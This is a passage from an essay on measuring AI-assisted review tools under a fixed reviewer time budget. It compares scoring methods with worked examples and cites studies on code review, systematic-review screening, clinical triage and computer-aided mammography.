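All the scores so far give a misspelled label and a security hole the same weight. Suppose 5 of the 50 defects are serious, and each does 20 times as much harm as any of the other 45. If we count each of those 45 as one unit of harm, the batch contains 45 + 100 = 145 units. Suppose also that A flags all 5 serious defects and B flags none.

In 300 minutes, the reviewer using A still confirms only about 18 defects, but on average these account for about 60 units of harm in total. The reviewer using B confirms 30 minor defects, worth 30 units, and can expect to add about 9 units by searching in the time left. Severity-weighted recall at budget is the harm in confirmed problems divided by the harm in all real problems. It is 41% for A and 27% for B, so weighting by severity reverses the result even though the flags and the minutes are the same.

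This could easily happen, since a tool may have short handling times because it reports shallow problems. But whoever sets the severity weights can decide which tool scores best. A report should therefore also give the unweighted counts for each severity level, so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Scores that count items instead of minutes

Minutes are harder to collect than counts, and many fields score tools by the number of items people must check. One such score is the number needed to evaluate, the average number of flags a reviewer must check to confirm one real problem. It equals 1/precision, so an evaluator needs only the reviewer's verdicts to compute it. The score is 2.0 for A and 1.7 for B, which implies that A takes 20% more work per defect, but A actually takes 2.4 times as many minutes per defect. The score also leaves out missed problems, so a tool can improve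 its score by dropping all its low-confidence flags.

#### Work saved over sampling

Medical researchers who write systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, may have to screen thousands of abstracts. They often score screening tools by work saved over sampling, the measure used in *Reducing workload in systematic review preparation using automated citation classification* (2006). At a recall of r, it is

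share of documents that nobody has to read − (1 − r)

The second term is the share of the reading that a person could save without a tool. Someone who reads documents in random order and stops after 95% of them saves 5% of the reading and finds about 95% of the relevant documents, so they score about zero. A tool that rejects everything saves all the reading but has a recall of zero, so it also scores zero.

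Researchers usually fix recall at 95%. At that level, the 2006 classifier reduced the number of articles needing manual review for 11 of 15 drug topics, and by at least half for three of them. More recent tools do not always reach that level. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025) tested language models on a review with 7,741 abstracts, 71 of which led to a study in the final review. Most of the models reliably rejected irrelevant abstracts but struggled to find the 71.

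If recall isn't fixed, a tool can appear to save more work by missing more records. *Performance and usability of machine learning for screening in systematic reviews* describes a simulation in which a tool called Abstrackr screened records without human help for a review of antipsychotics. With a larger training set, the estimated time saved rose from 183 to 193 hours, but the proportion of records it wrongly left out also rose, from 28% to 41%.

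The highest possible score depends on the base rate. *Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks* (2022) points out that at 95% recall, a tool can reach about 0.9 if 5% of documents are relevant but less than 0.5 if half are. Scores from different collections are therefore not comparable, even for the same tool.

Neither A nor B flags 95% of the defects, so comparing them requires a lower recall. At 60% recall, a reviewer using A checks about 60 flags and leaves 940 items unread, which gives a score of 0.94 − 0.40 = 0.54. B scores 0.55. The scores are almost identical, although the reviewer needs 510 minutes with A and 210 with B.

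Some researchers convert the items saved into hours by assuming a fixed time for each. *Assessing the Ability of ChatGPT to Screen Articles for Systematic Reviews* (2023) assumed about one minute per article, so the 701 articles that GPT-3.5 saved in one dataset became 11.7 hours. This conversion adds no information about time, because every tool's hours are its article count divided by 60. According to *A semi-supervised approach using label propagation to support citation screening*, an experienced reviewer takes 30 seconds on average to judge a citation, but can take several minutes when the topic is complex. If a tool mostly removes obviously irrelevant articles, which people reject fastest, a fixed time per article will overstate the saving.

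#### Recall at 20% effort

Researchers who predict which code changes contain bugs have long included a budget in their scores. One such score, recall at 20% effort, is the share of all defective changes that a reviewer would find if they inspected changes in the order the tool ranked them and stopped after using 20% of the total effort. *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction* (2017) defines effort as the time or labour needed for inspection. It also describes EALR, a model that ranks changes by predicted defectiveness divided by effort. This is close to ranking by value per minute, except that every defect has the same value.

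Most of these researchers measure effort in lines of code, which can favor methods that require many switches between changes. Yang and colleagues reported that a simple rule called LT found 12–27% more defective changes than EALR at 20% effort. LT needs no training and puts changes to the smallest files first. These changes tend to be short, so a reviewer opens many of them before reaching 20% of the lines, and the line count doesn't include the time spent switching between them. Huang, Xia and Lo (2018) re-examined that result in *Revisiting supervised and unsupervised models for effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction*. Their own trained model, CBS+, found about as many defective changes as LT with far fewer switches.

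Lines of code may be a poor guide even to reading time. *Critical Considerations on Effort-aware Software Defect Prediction Metrics* (2025) cites a study by Shihab and colleagues in which complexity measures tracked effort better than lines of code did. The 2025 paper measured effort both ways when scoring the same prediction model, and sometimes got quite different scores.

Measuring effort by the number of items reviewed would mislead the team choosing between A and B. A's 80 flags are only 8% of the items, within a 20% budget, so A would win with a recall of at least 80% against about 60% for B. But if a full reading takes 3 minutes per item, the whole batch takes 3,000 minutes, and reviewing A's flags takes 23% of that time, which exceeds the 20% budget.

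### Reviewers who might stop early

A fixed budget assumes that the reviewer keeps working until the time runs out. Some reviewers give up on a tool sooner, particularly if its first few flags are false, so researchers in defect prediction also report initial false alarms, the number of false flags before the first correct one. An evaluator needs the order of the flags and the verdict on each. If the order is random, the expected number is

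false flags / (correct flags + 1)

which is about 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B. Those false flags would take the reviewer about 12 minutes with A and 2 with B.

Huang and colleagues found that CBS+ had significantly fewer initial false alarms than LT, and fewer switches. Similarly, *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022) found that untrained rules often came close to trained models on recall at 20% effort but did clearly worse on initial false alarms. The initial false alarm count depends only on the top of the list, so a tool that put one correct flag first and 50 false flags after it would score a perfect zero. The count can also vary a lot from batch to batch, so an average over many batches is more useful than the count from one.

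Time-biased gain covers the whole list. Smucker and Clarke (2012), in *Time-Based Calibration of Effectiveness Measures*, developed it for search engines, where many older measures treated every result as taking the same time to examine. The formula is

time-biased gain = Σ g(k) × D(T(k))

Here g(k) is the value of the k-th result, T(k) is how long the user takes to reach it, and D(t) is the chance that the user is still working after t minutes. For reviewing flags, g could be 1 for a correct flag and 0 for a false one. A common choice for D is a decay with half-life h, D(t) = 2^(−t/h), so half of users have stopped after h minutes and three quarters after 2h.

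An evaluator needs to know how long people spend on each kind of result and when they stop. With this information, the score can account for factors such as long documents and near-duplicates. Clarke (2013) also points out in *Time-Biased Gain* that the score has meaningful units, such as the number of relevant documents a user sees.

With a half-life of 120 minutes and excluding unaided search, time-biased gain is about 10 defects for A and 17 for B. With a half-life of 1,000 minutes, it is about 32 for A and 28 for B. A overtakes B at a half-life of roughly 500 minutes. Because the half-life affects the ranking much as a budget does, a report needs to state it.

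A half-life measured on people who search for their own purposes is a poor guide to paid reviewers on a fixed shift. For these reviewers, D(t) can be 1 until the budget runs out and 0 afterwards, an option that *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) also allows. Time-biased gain then equals the number of problems confirmed within the budget, and dividing it by the number of real problems gives recall at budget.

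### Net benefit

Doctors who decide whom to send for a biopsy also have to weigh misses against false alarms. Vickers and Elkin proposed a score for such decisions in *Decision curve analysis* (2006):

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients. The threshold probability p is the lowest risk at which the doctor and patient would choose to act. A doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one aggressive cancer has a threshold of 10%. A 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9, so nine unnecessary biopsies cancel out the benefit of finding one cancer.

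Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, consider a test for aggressive prostate cancer in a group of men, 10% of whom have it. The test detects 40% of the cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men, so among 100 men it finds 4 cancers and leads to 9 unnecessary biopsies. At a 10% threshold, a doctor would accept 10 biopsies to find one cancer, so the 9 unnecessary biopsies offset one cancer found and the net benefit is 3 per 100 men. Biopsying every man finds all 10 cancers but leads to 90 unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of zero. If the doctor would accept 20 biopsies per cancer, the net benefit is about 3.5 for the test and 5.3 for biopsying everyone, so the test is no longer worth using. A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds for the test, for acting on everyone and for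 acting on no one.

When a tool states its confidence, net benefit is more useful than the area under the ROC curve because it can detect miscalibration. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's risk estimates by 10. The ranking and the ROC area stay the same, but a patient with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and turn down the biopsy. An oversight tool with the same fault would still rank flags well, but most of the useful ones would fall below its threshold and not reach a reviewer.

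At a threshold of 10%, A has a net benefit of 35.6 defects per 1,000 items and B has 27.8. A scores higher at any threshold below one third because the formula gives all false positives the same weight, so A's 12-minute false flags count as much as B's 3-minute ones.

The team can correct this by measuring everything in minutes. If catching a defect is worth S minutes of reviewer time, A is worth 40S − 680 minutes and B is worth 30S − 210. A is better if S is above 47. But this score, like net benefit, assumes that someone acts on every flag. With 300 minutes, the reviewer can't handle all of A's flags, however much a defect is worth.

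Vickers and colleagues allow for the burden of running the test. They ask how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one case, and subtract 1 divided by that number from the score. This works for an unpleasant procedure that every patient undergoes, but it doesn't help much with flags, because the reviewer spends time handling each flag, not running the tool on each item.

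The threshold must also reflect the preferences of the people who will use the tool. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* adds up net benefit over a range of thresholds to get one number for each classifier. This makes the classifiers easy to rank, but the range can include thresholds that no clinic would choose. In the biopsy example, Vickers and colleagues stop their curve at 20% because they consider it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy.

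### The share of human review needed to reach a target

When an AI settles some cases itself, an organisation may want to fix the quality of the final results and ask how much human review that takes. This is the approach of *READY or Not*, where the policy goes by the AI's stated confidence in each answer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers that the policy accepts without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. The score is the smallest review share, 1 − c, at which R meets the target.

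Chatrath and colleagues chose a confidence cut-off for each system on 375 clinical audits and tested it on another 375. A system qualified if the lower end of its 95% confidence bound was above the target of 76%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were only 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy, qualified with 39.2% and 29.6% human review, respectively. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. By the formula, about 84% of its answers accepted without review were correct, compared with about 78% of GPT-5.4's.

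Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the cases right, however many there were and however hard, rather than having people review them. They also calculated the lowest accuracy at which each system would still qualify, which was 68% for Sonnet 5, 81% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. GPT-5.6-Luna would therefore have failed to qualify if reviewers had been slightly less accurate than assumed.

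The review share at a single target can also be misleading. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate without review, and Qwen's confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on only 33.9%. The possible cut-offs for review are limited by the confidence levels a system states, and Qwen's nearest one gave a reliability of 87%, far above the target. Gemini-3.1-Pro used just five confidence levels and met the target only when every case went to a person. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

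The score is based on the number of cases people review, not the time they spend on them. Cases that an AI is unsure about may well take people longer than average, and how much longer may vary between systems. If Sonnet 5's reviewed cases each took a third longer than GPT-5.4's, the two systems would need the same total reviewer time. Reliability also counts all failures equally, although the framework lets an organisation add a separate limit on serious ones.

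The same method works for A and B if the team accepts every unflagged item. Without review, 95% of the items are already free of defects. To raise that to 98%, the reviewer must check about 6% of the items with A or 5% with B. The tools look nearly equal on this score, as they do on work saved over sampling, but the review again takes 510 minutes with A and 210 with B. Only A can reach 99% from flags alone, because B doesn't flag enough of the defects.

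### What a report should give

For the two tools, the scores and the data they require are as follows:

| Score | Tool A | Tool B | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.615 | 0.600 | Verdicts on flags, missed defects |
| Confirmed defects per hour | 3.5 | 8.6 | Verdicts, minutes |
| Recall at 300 minutes | 35% | 63% | Verdicts, minutes, missed defects |
| Number needed to evaluate | 2.0 | 1.7 | Verdicts |
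| Work saved over sampling, at 60% recall | 0.54 | 0.55 | Verdicts, missed defects |
| Initial false alarms | 1.0 | 0.6 | Verdicts, order of flags |
| Time-biased gain, half-life 120 minutes | 10 | 17 | Verdicts, minutes, when reviewers stop |
| Net benefit, threshold 10% | 0.036 | 0.028 | Verdicts, users' threshold |
| Review share for 98% reliability | 6% | 5% | Verdicts, missed defects, reviewers' accuracy |

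B wins by a wide margin on the three scores that include minutes. On most of the others, the tools are close or A is ahead. Recall at budget is the best headline figure for a team with fixed hours, and it takes only a few more numbers to let readers with a different budget work out their own result:

- the attention budget in minutes, and the number of items it had to cover
- recall at that budget for reviewers with the tool and for reviewers with the same time and no tool, with serious problems listed separately
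- the same recall at half and at twice the budget
- the number of correct flags and of false flags, with the average handling time for each
- the estimated total number of real problems, and how the evaluator arrived at it

The comparison with no tool also gives the rate of unaided search, which a reader needs if the budget leaves time after every flag has been checked. Given a report like this on A and B, a team with 300 minutes per batch would choose B, and a team with 700 would choose A.

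## Measuring the minutes and the misses

In the comparison of tools A and B, the handling times and the total of 50 defects were given. In a real evaluation, someone has to measure the times and estimate the total.

### What the clock should cover

After reading a flag, the reviewer may need to open other files or earlier scans, test whether the problem is real, repair it or send it back, and then return to the interrupted work. Measuring only the reading time favours tools whose flags are short and vague.

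An AI tool may also take up the time of people it wasn't meant for. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani et al., 2025) describes a tool at Meta that drafted a code fix for each comment a reviewer had left. The fixes were meant for the code's author, but in a randomised trial reviews took over 5% longer because reviewers were checking the fixes too. Meta would have missed this slowdown if it had timed only the people who wrote the code. The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the fixes on reviewers' screens.

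Meta separately measured the time reviewers spent actively examining a change, the time the change spent in review, and the total time from publication to closure. Only the first counts against the attention budget, but the others can reveal delays. Similarly, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* separates the time a scan waits before a radiologist opens it from the time the radiologist takes to finish the report. Reordering the queue changes how long each scan waits, but it doesn't give the radiologist more time.

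Total times are hard to interpret on their own. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), code changes took longer to close after a company introduced an AI reviewer. Developers may have spent the extra time fixing real problems the AI found, which would be a benefit, or dealing with false flags.

Timing a single step can mislead in the other direction. Observers in *Ambient scribe in general practice* timed doctors before and after they began using an AI that drafts notes from the conversation. Documentation took 42.7 seconds less per consultation, but the consultations were no shorter. According to *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations*, work other than interpreting images, together with switching between tasks, can take up to half of a radiologist's day. When it takes half, a tool that cuts reading time by 20% frees only 10% of the day.

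### How logs go wrong

Software logs are easy to collect and can cover thousands of cases, but they record how long a case was open, including any time spent on phone calls or lunch. Researchers therefore usually discard the longest times. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* left out chest X-rays that took more than 51 seconds, and *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool* left out CT scans that took more than 40 minutes.

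A long review time may also mean a hard case, or a false flag that was difficult to rule out. Suppose 90 flags take 2 minutes each and 10 take 30 minutes each. Together they take 480 minutes, an average of 4.8 minutes per flag. If the evaluator discards times over 20 minutes, the average falls to 2, and the evaluator will conclude that all 100 flags can be reviewed in 200 minutes.

The median is also 2 minutes. Researchers often prefer medians because review times are skewed, with many short ones and a few very long ones. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) found this skew in code review. A median describes the typical flag well, but an attention budget is a total, and only the mean gives the total when multiplied by the number of flags. An evaluator can report the mean with and without the cut-off and check some of the longest times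 against screen recordings.

Logs are even less reliable when people do several things at once. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that some developers struggled to say how long a task took when they used AI agents, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Timing the whole session and counting everything produced in it may be better.

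### Why self-reported savings are weak evidence

Reviewers' estimates of how much time a tool saves them can be wrong, though they are easier to collect than measured times. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR tested such estimates with software developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

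The same developers accurately reported how long each task took. On tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the recordings and 24% by the developers' own figures. Estimating the time AI saved is harder than timing a task because it depends on how long the same task would have taken without AI, which the developer never observed.

Other groups also misjudged how much time AI saved them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds on simple tasks, but it saved 7.5. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a study in which 86.5% of 252 physicians thought an AI note-taker had reduced their documentation time. These perceptions had no overall association with the measured change.

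The evidence from *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* is less clear. Logs, which covered only the heaviest users, showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes. Most clinicians reported saving hours a week, but that survey question was about work outside clinic hours and went to everyone in the pilot.

### Time saved and escaped defects

A shorter time is only an improvement if the work is still good enough. Lijo therefore measures a pair of quantities on finished work:

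time saved = 1 − (mean time with the tool / mean time without it)

excess escaped defects = share of finished work with a defect when people use the tool − the same share when they don't

Task time runs from when a worker receives the task until they hand over the result. A defect is anything that an independent audit would find and the task's owner would send back. The break-even defect cost is the mean minutes saved per task divided by the increase in escaped defects per task. In the earlier example, people using the tool finished each task 18 minutes sooner, but three more tasks in every hundred ended with a defect. The break-even defect cost is 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes, so the tool is worth using only if the actual cost of an escaped defect is below 600 minutes.

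The test is reversed for a tool that slows work but reduces defects. If it adds 6 minutes per task and prevents two defects per hundred tasks, it is worth using when preventing one defect is worth more than 300 minutes. A tool that both saves time and reduces defects is worth using no matter how many minutes preventing a defect is worth.

The excess in escaped defects is often a small difference between two small shares, so the break-even cost can be very uncertain. If the data are consistent with one to six extra defects per hundred, the break-even cost in the first example could range from 1,800 minutes down to 300.

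If reviewers use all of a fixed attention budget, the time saved is always zero, so the tool's whole effect appears in what they miss.

### One study, two slowdowns

Even with good data, the estimate of time saved depends on how the researcher averages. Suppose a tool makes a 10-minute task take 12 minutes and a 100-minute task take 90. The geometric mean of the proportional changes, which weights each task equally, shows a 4% slowdown. But total time falls by 7%, from 110 minutes to 102.

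Lijo recalculated the METR study's slowdown from its public data. For the same 246 tasks, the slowdown was 19% by geometric mean, which Becker and colleagues used, and 24% by total time. Task length explains little of this gap. Times in the AI group were more spread out, and very long times raise a total more than they raise a geometric mean.

Both figures adjust for how hard the developers expected each task to be. Without that adjustment, the slowdown in total time rises to 34%, because developers had expected the tasks randomly assigned to AI to take 9% longer than the others. The 24% figure is more useful for a team with fixed hours, because the team's budget is also a total. But it is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 53%.

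Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the data can't show how often AI helped. Lijo calculates that they are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks. The closest thing to a measure of escaped defects is the time developers spent on fixes after someone else had reviewed their code. It averaged 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

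### Planting defects

Review time leaves a record, but missed defects usually don't, so an evaluator can plant defects and count how many the reviewers catch. OpenAI did this when it tested CriticGPT, a model that criticises code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers reviewed code with planted issues. Some started with an AI-written review that already listed 42% of the issues on average, and others started without one. In both groups, the median final review listed 50% of the issues.

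Planted defects can be much easier to find than natural ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five language models on 100 code changes with artificial bugs and 50 real bug fixes. The best model's F1 score was 0.847 on the artificial bugs and 0.066 on the real ones. The artificial changes had a median length of 5 lines and contained well-known kinds of error, while the real ones had a median of 117 lines and often mixed the fix with other edits.

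The true gap is probably smaller than those scores suggest. Kumar and colleagues had no human labels for the real bugs, so they treated the code that each fix removed or changed as the bug's location, even though some of those edits only changed formatting. On a separate set of 50 real changes with problems that people had selected, the same model scored 0.364, still less than half its score on artificial bugs.

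Recall on planted defects also depends heavily on who plants them. In his experiment with financial briefs, Lijo found that the AI reviewer caught 89% of the figures taken from the wrong company, which left a duplicate number in the brief, but only 44–67% of the other kinds of error. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. Reusing real errors that once got past review can make a test more realistic. The planted defects should also be rare, because people tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones.

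Planting errors in test documents can make precision look too low. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a test with five planted errors in each of 30 documents. Any other finding counted as a false positive, even if it correctly identified an error that was already there. Someone should judge those extra findings by hand before scoring.

### Auditing finished work

To find natural defects, an independent auditor checks a sample of finished work from both the group that used the tool and the group that didn't, without knowing which group the work came from. Auditing only the assisted group would make the tool seem responsible for defects that people also miss without it.

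Auditors miss defects too. Suppose 10% of the assisted work and 4% of the unassisted work contain a defect, and the auditor finds half of the defects in each group. The measured shares are 5% and 2%, so the measured excess is 3 points instead of 6, which doubles the break-even defect cost. An auditor who misses the same share of defects in both groups can't create a false difference, but will make a tool that trades quality for speed look better than it is.

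When a tool decides what people look at, the audit should include a random sample of the items it didn't flag. Otherwise, problems that both the tool and the reviewer missed will never be counted. If a share q of these items is bad, the chance that n random audits all come back clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true share is below q, that chance must be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

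This is the rule of three. At 6 minutes per audit, it gives the following:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean audits needed | Auditor time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 6 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 30 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 hours |

A tool can have low recall even when few of the items it leaves unflagged are bad. The 90% tool from the first example flagged 59 of 1,000 items, including 9 of the 10 bad ones. Suppose an auditor who doesn't know the true total checks 299 of the other 941 items and finds no problems. That rules out eight or more missed problems but not seven, so the tool's recall could still be as low as 9 out of 16, or 56%. The audit would also take 30 hours, and the reviewer in that example had two.

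The rule also assumes that the audits are independent and that the auditor would notice a defect. Lijo's 140 clean AI-written briefs would put the error rate below 2.1%, but he calls that count generous because the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings. An auditor who catches only half of all defects needs about twice as many clean audits to support the same bound.

### Two-stage sampling

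An AI can make audits cheaper without replacing the human auditor. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes that an AI rate every item and people rate a random subset. If every item has the same chance of selection, the estimate is

average AI rating of all items + average of (human rating − AI rating) in the subset

Suppose an AI judges that 4% of 2,000 finished items contain a missed defect. People rate a random 100 of these items and find missed defects in 7, while the AI had marked 5 of the same 100. The AI's rate was 2 percentage points too low in this sample, so the corrected estimate is 6%. Because the evaluator controls the chance that a person rates each item, a bad AI judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

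Let n* be the number of human ratings that the evaluator would need without the AI, N the number of items that the AI rates, and R² the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI's ratings predict. Kim's sample-size formula, rearranged, gives the number of human ratings needed:

n = n* × (1 − R²) × N / (N − R²n*)

With an R² of 0.7 and 2,000 AI ratings, 65 human ratings are as informative as 200 without the AI. More AI ratings would hardly reduce the number of human ratings needed, which can't fall below 200 × (1 − R²), or 60.

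When problems are rare, even a good detector may have a low R². At a 1% base rate, the tool with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has an R² of only about 0.13, so using its flags as the AI ratings would save at most 13% of the human work.

People can give fewer ratings if they concentrate on the items where the AI is worst at predicting them. In one of Kim's examples, the AI predicts human ratings well for half of the items (R² of 0.8) and badly for the other half (R² of 0.3). The best plan needs 94 human ratings, 33 from the first half and 61 from the second, while a plan that concentrates on the first half needs 195 for the same precision.

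The same idea applies to flags. In a large batch reviewed by the 90% tool, only 6% of items are flagged. If auditors take about two fifths of their sample from those items, they can estimate the total number of problems with about 73% fewer ratings than a simple random sample would need. They need rough error rates from a pilot to plan the sample.

### Comparing study designs

In a crossover reader study, each person reviews cases both with and without the tool. This keeps differences between people, which can be large, out of the comparison. Each of the two readers in *Automatic longitudinal assessment of brain metastases improves detection of disease progression* measured tumours by hand and with AI. The AI cut one reader's median time by 66% and the other's by 37%, so two readers are too few to show what a typical reader would gain. The order of the sessions should also vary, because if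 everyone works without the tool first, gains from practice look like a benefit of the tool.

A randomised trial in real work can include interruptions, ordinary caseloads and the pressure of other tasks, but participants may not follow the rules they are assigned. Kim and colleagues report a trial at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference in which some reviewers were banned from using language models and others were allowed limited use. Which policy reviewers were assigned had almost no effect on paper scores or decisions. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. The trial therefore measured the effect of the policy, which may be smaller than the effect of using a language model.

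People may also refuse to work without AI. When METR repeated its developer study, starting in August 2025, 30% to 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The estimated change in task time with AI was −18% for developers from the first study and −4% for new ones, and both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that would benefit most were missing. It is considering alternatives, including shorter, better-paid experiments and assigning each developer to one condition for all their tasks.

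The unit of assignment matters even more when the budget is fixed. Suppose each item is randomly assigned to be reviewed with or without the tool's flags. False flags on some items use up minutes that the reviewer would have spent on the others, so recall falls in both groups and the comparison hides some of the harm. Assigning whole shifts or batches avoids this. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* used a similar design, with the AI's results hidden in September and November 2021 and shown in October and December.

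A before-and-after study is often the only option once an organisation has bought a tool for everyone. *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool* compared 10,966 CT scans from before the tool was introduced with 10,342 from afterwards, leaving out two months while radiologists got used to it. Such studies can cover a whole department at its real workload. But staff, caseload and other software can change over the same period, and a study of a single switch can't separate the effects of those changes from the tool's.

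| Design | Main strength | Main weakness | Can it show recall at budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover reader study | Compares each person with themselves | Artificial cases and working conditions | Yes, if the whole session has a time limit |
| Trial randomised by item | Many comparisons from few people | Items compete for the same minutes | No |
| Trial randomised by shift or batch | Includes the tool's effect on other items | Needs many shifts | Yes, with audits in both groups |
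| Before-and-after study | Real workload, whole organisation | Other things change too | Only roughly, with audits in both periods |

### Why the experiment needs a time limit

Many experiments let reviewers take as long as they like on each item. That can show how well people judge with a tool's help, but false flags then take no time away from finding defects. Without a time limit, tool A would score better than tool B, although reviewers with only 300 minutes find far more defects using B.

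Counting what reviewers had found by minute 300 of a study with no time limit shows what they would find under a 300-minute limit only if they review the same way when they know time is short. But participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their checking of AI agents to the stakes and the time available, and that under pressure they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. Spending longer also doesn't guarantee better checking. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), people who said they reviewed AI-labelled code more carefully spent longer on it but were no more thorough.

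Jain and colleagues paid their fact-checkers by the hour and told them to value quality over the number of tasks they finished. This suits their question of whether AI help makes people's judgments more accurate, but it can't show how many errors a team would catch in a fixed number of hours. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) came closer to a fixed budget, giving participants one hour for up to 17 questions and encouraging them to spend no more than 10 minutes on each. Anyone who spent the full 10 minutes on each question would have finished only six.

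To measure recall at budget, an experiment should give reviewers more work than they can finish, limit the total time and let them decide how to spend it. Problems in items that nobody opened count as misses. Each session gives only one result, so the experiment needs many more reviewer-hours than one that compares individual items. It needs fewer reviewers if each one does sessions both with and without the tool, in random order and on different batches.

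## What false flags and long queues do to reviewers

The comparison of tools A and B assumed that the reviewer works at a steady speed and judges every flag correctly. In practice, speed and accuracy can change with the number of flags and how many are false. A fairly small change can decide which tool is better. With 680 minutes, a reviewer confirms 40 defects using A and about 38 using B. A loses that lead if the reviewer wrongly dismisses more than about 5% of its correct flags and none of B's. This could easily happen because A raises twice as many false flags.

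### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on medical images for radiologists. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammograms (X-rays of the breast) in 1998. Radiologists have to read each mammogram before they see the marks. They can then add findings based on the marks, but they must not drop a finding just because CAD didn't mark it.

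An early study by Freer and Ulissey (2001) was encouraging. Nover, Jagtap and colleagues (2009) report in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* that CAD raised the number of cancers found in this study by 19.5%, while the share of women called back for more tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. Across the 12,860 women in the study, that is about 150 more callbacks for 8 more cancers, or 19 extra callbacks per extra cancer. The radiologists rejected 97.4% of CAD's marks.

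Results from ordinary practice were much worse. Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 mammography facilities in three US states introduced CAD. Their radiologists then called women back after 13.2% of mammograms, up from 10.1%, and the biopsy rate rose by 20%, but they found hardly any more cancers per 1,000 mammograms. Their recall (sensitivity) rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could be due to chance because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. If the increase was real, finding one more cancer took about 157 more callbacks and 15 more biopsies.

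*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it. The mammograms came from 66 US facilities between 2003 and 2009, as CAD became routine. Cancer registries showed which women were diagnosed within a year, so the researchers could also count the cancers that radiologists missed.

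| Comparison | Cancers caught without CAD | Cancers caught with CAD | Healthy women cleared without CAD | Healthy women cleared with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven facilities, before and after adopting CAD | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| All 271 radiologists in Lehman and colleagues | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| The 107 of them who read both with and without CAD | 89.6% | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% |

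Over the whole sample, radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without CAD. The last row is the most worrying because it compares radiologists with themselves and suggests they missed more cancers with CAD. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result. The comparison covers only a subgroup, and some of these radiologists used CAD at one site but not at another, so their patients may have differed too.

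### Why the early promise did not carry over

Many early studies measured whether CAD could mark cancers on selected mammograms, but a correct mark only helps if the radiologist can tell it apart from the false ones. In the most optimistic case Lehman and colleagues consider, CAD helps radiologists find one more cancer per 1,000 women, in addition to the four or five they would have found anyway. To find it, they would have to recognise the right mark among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

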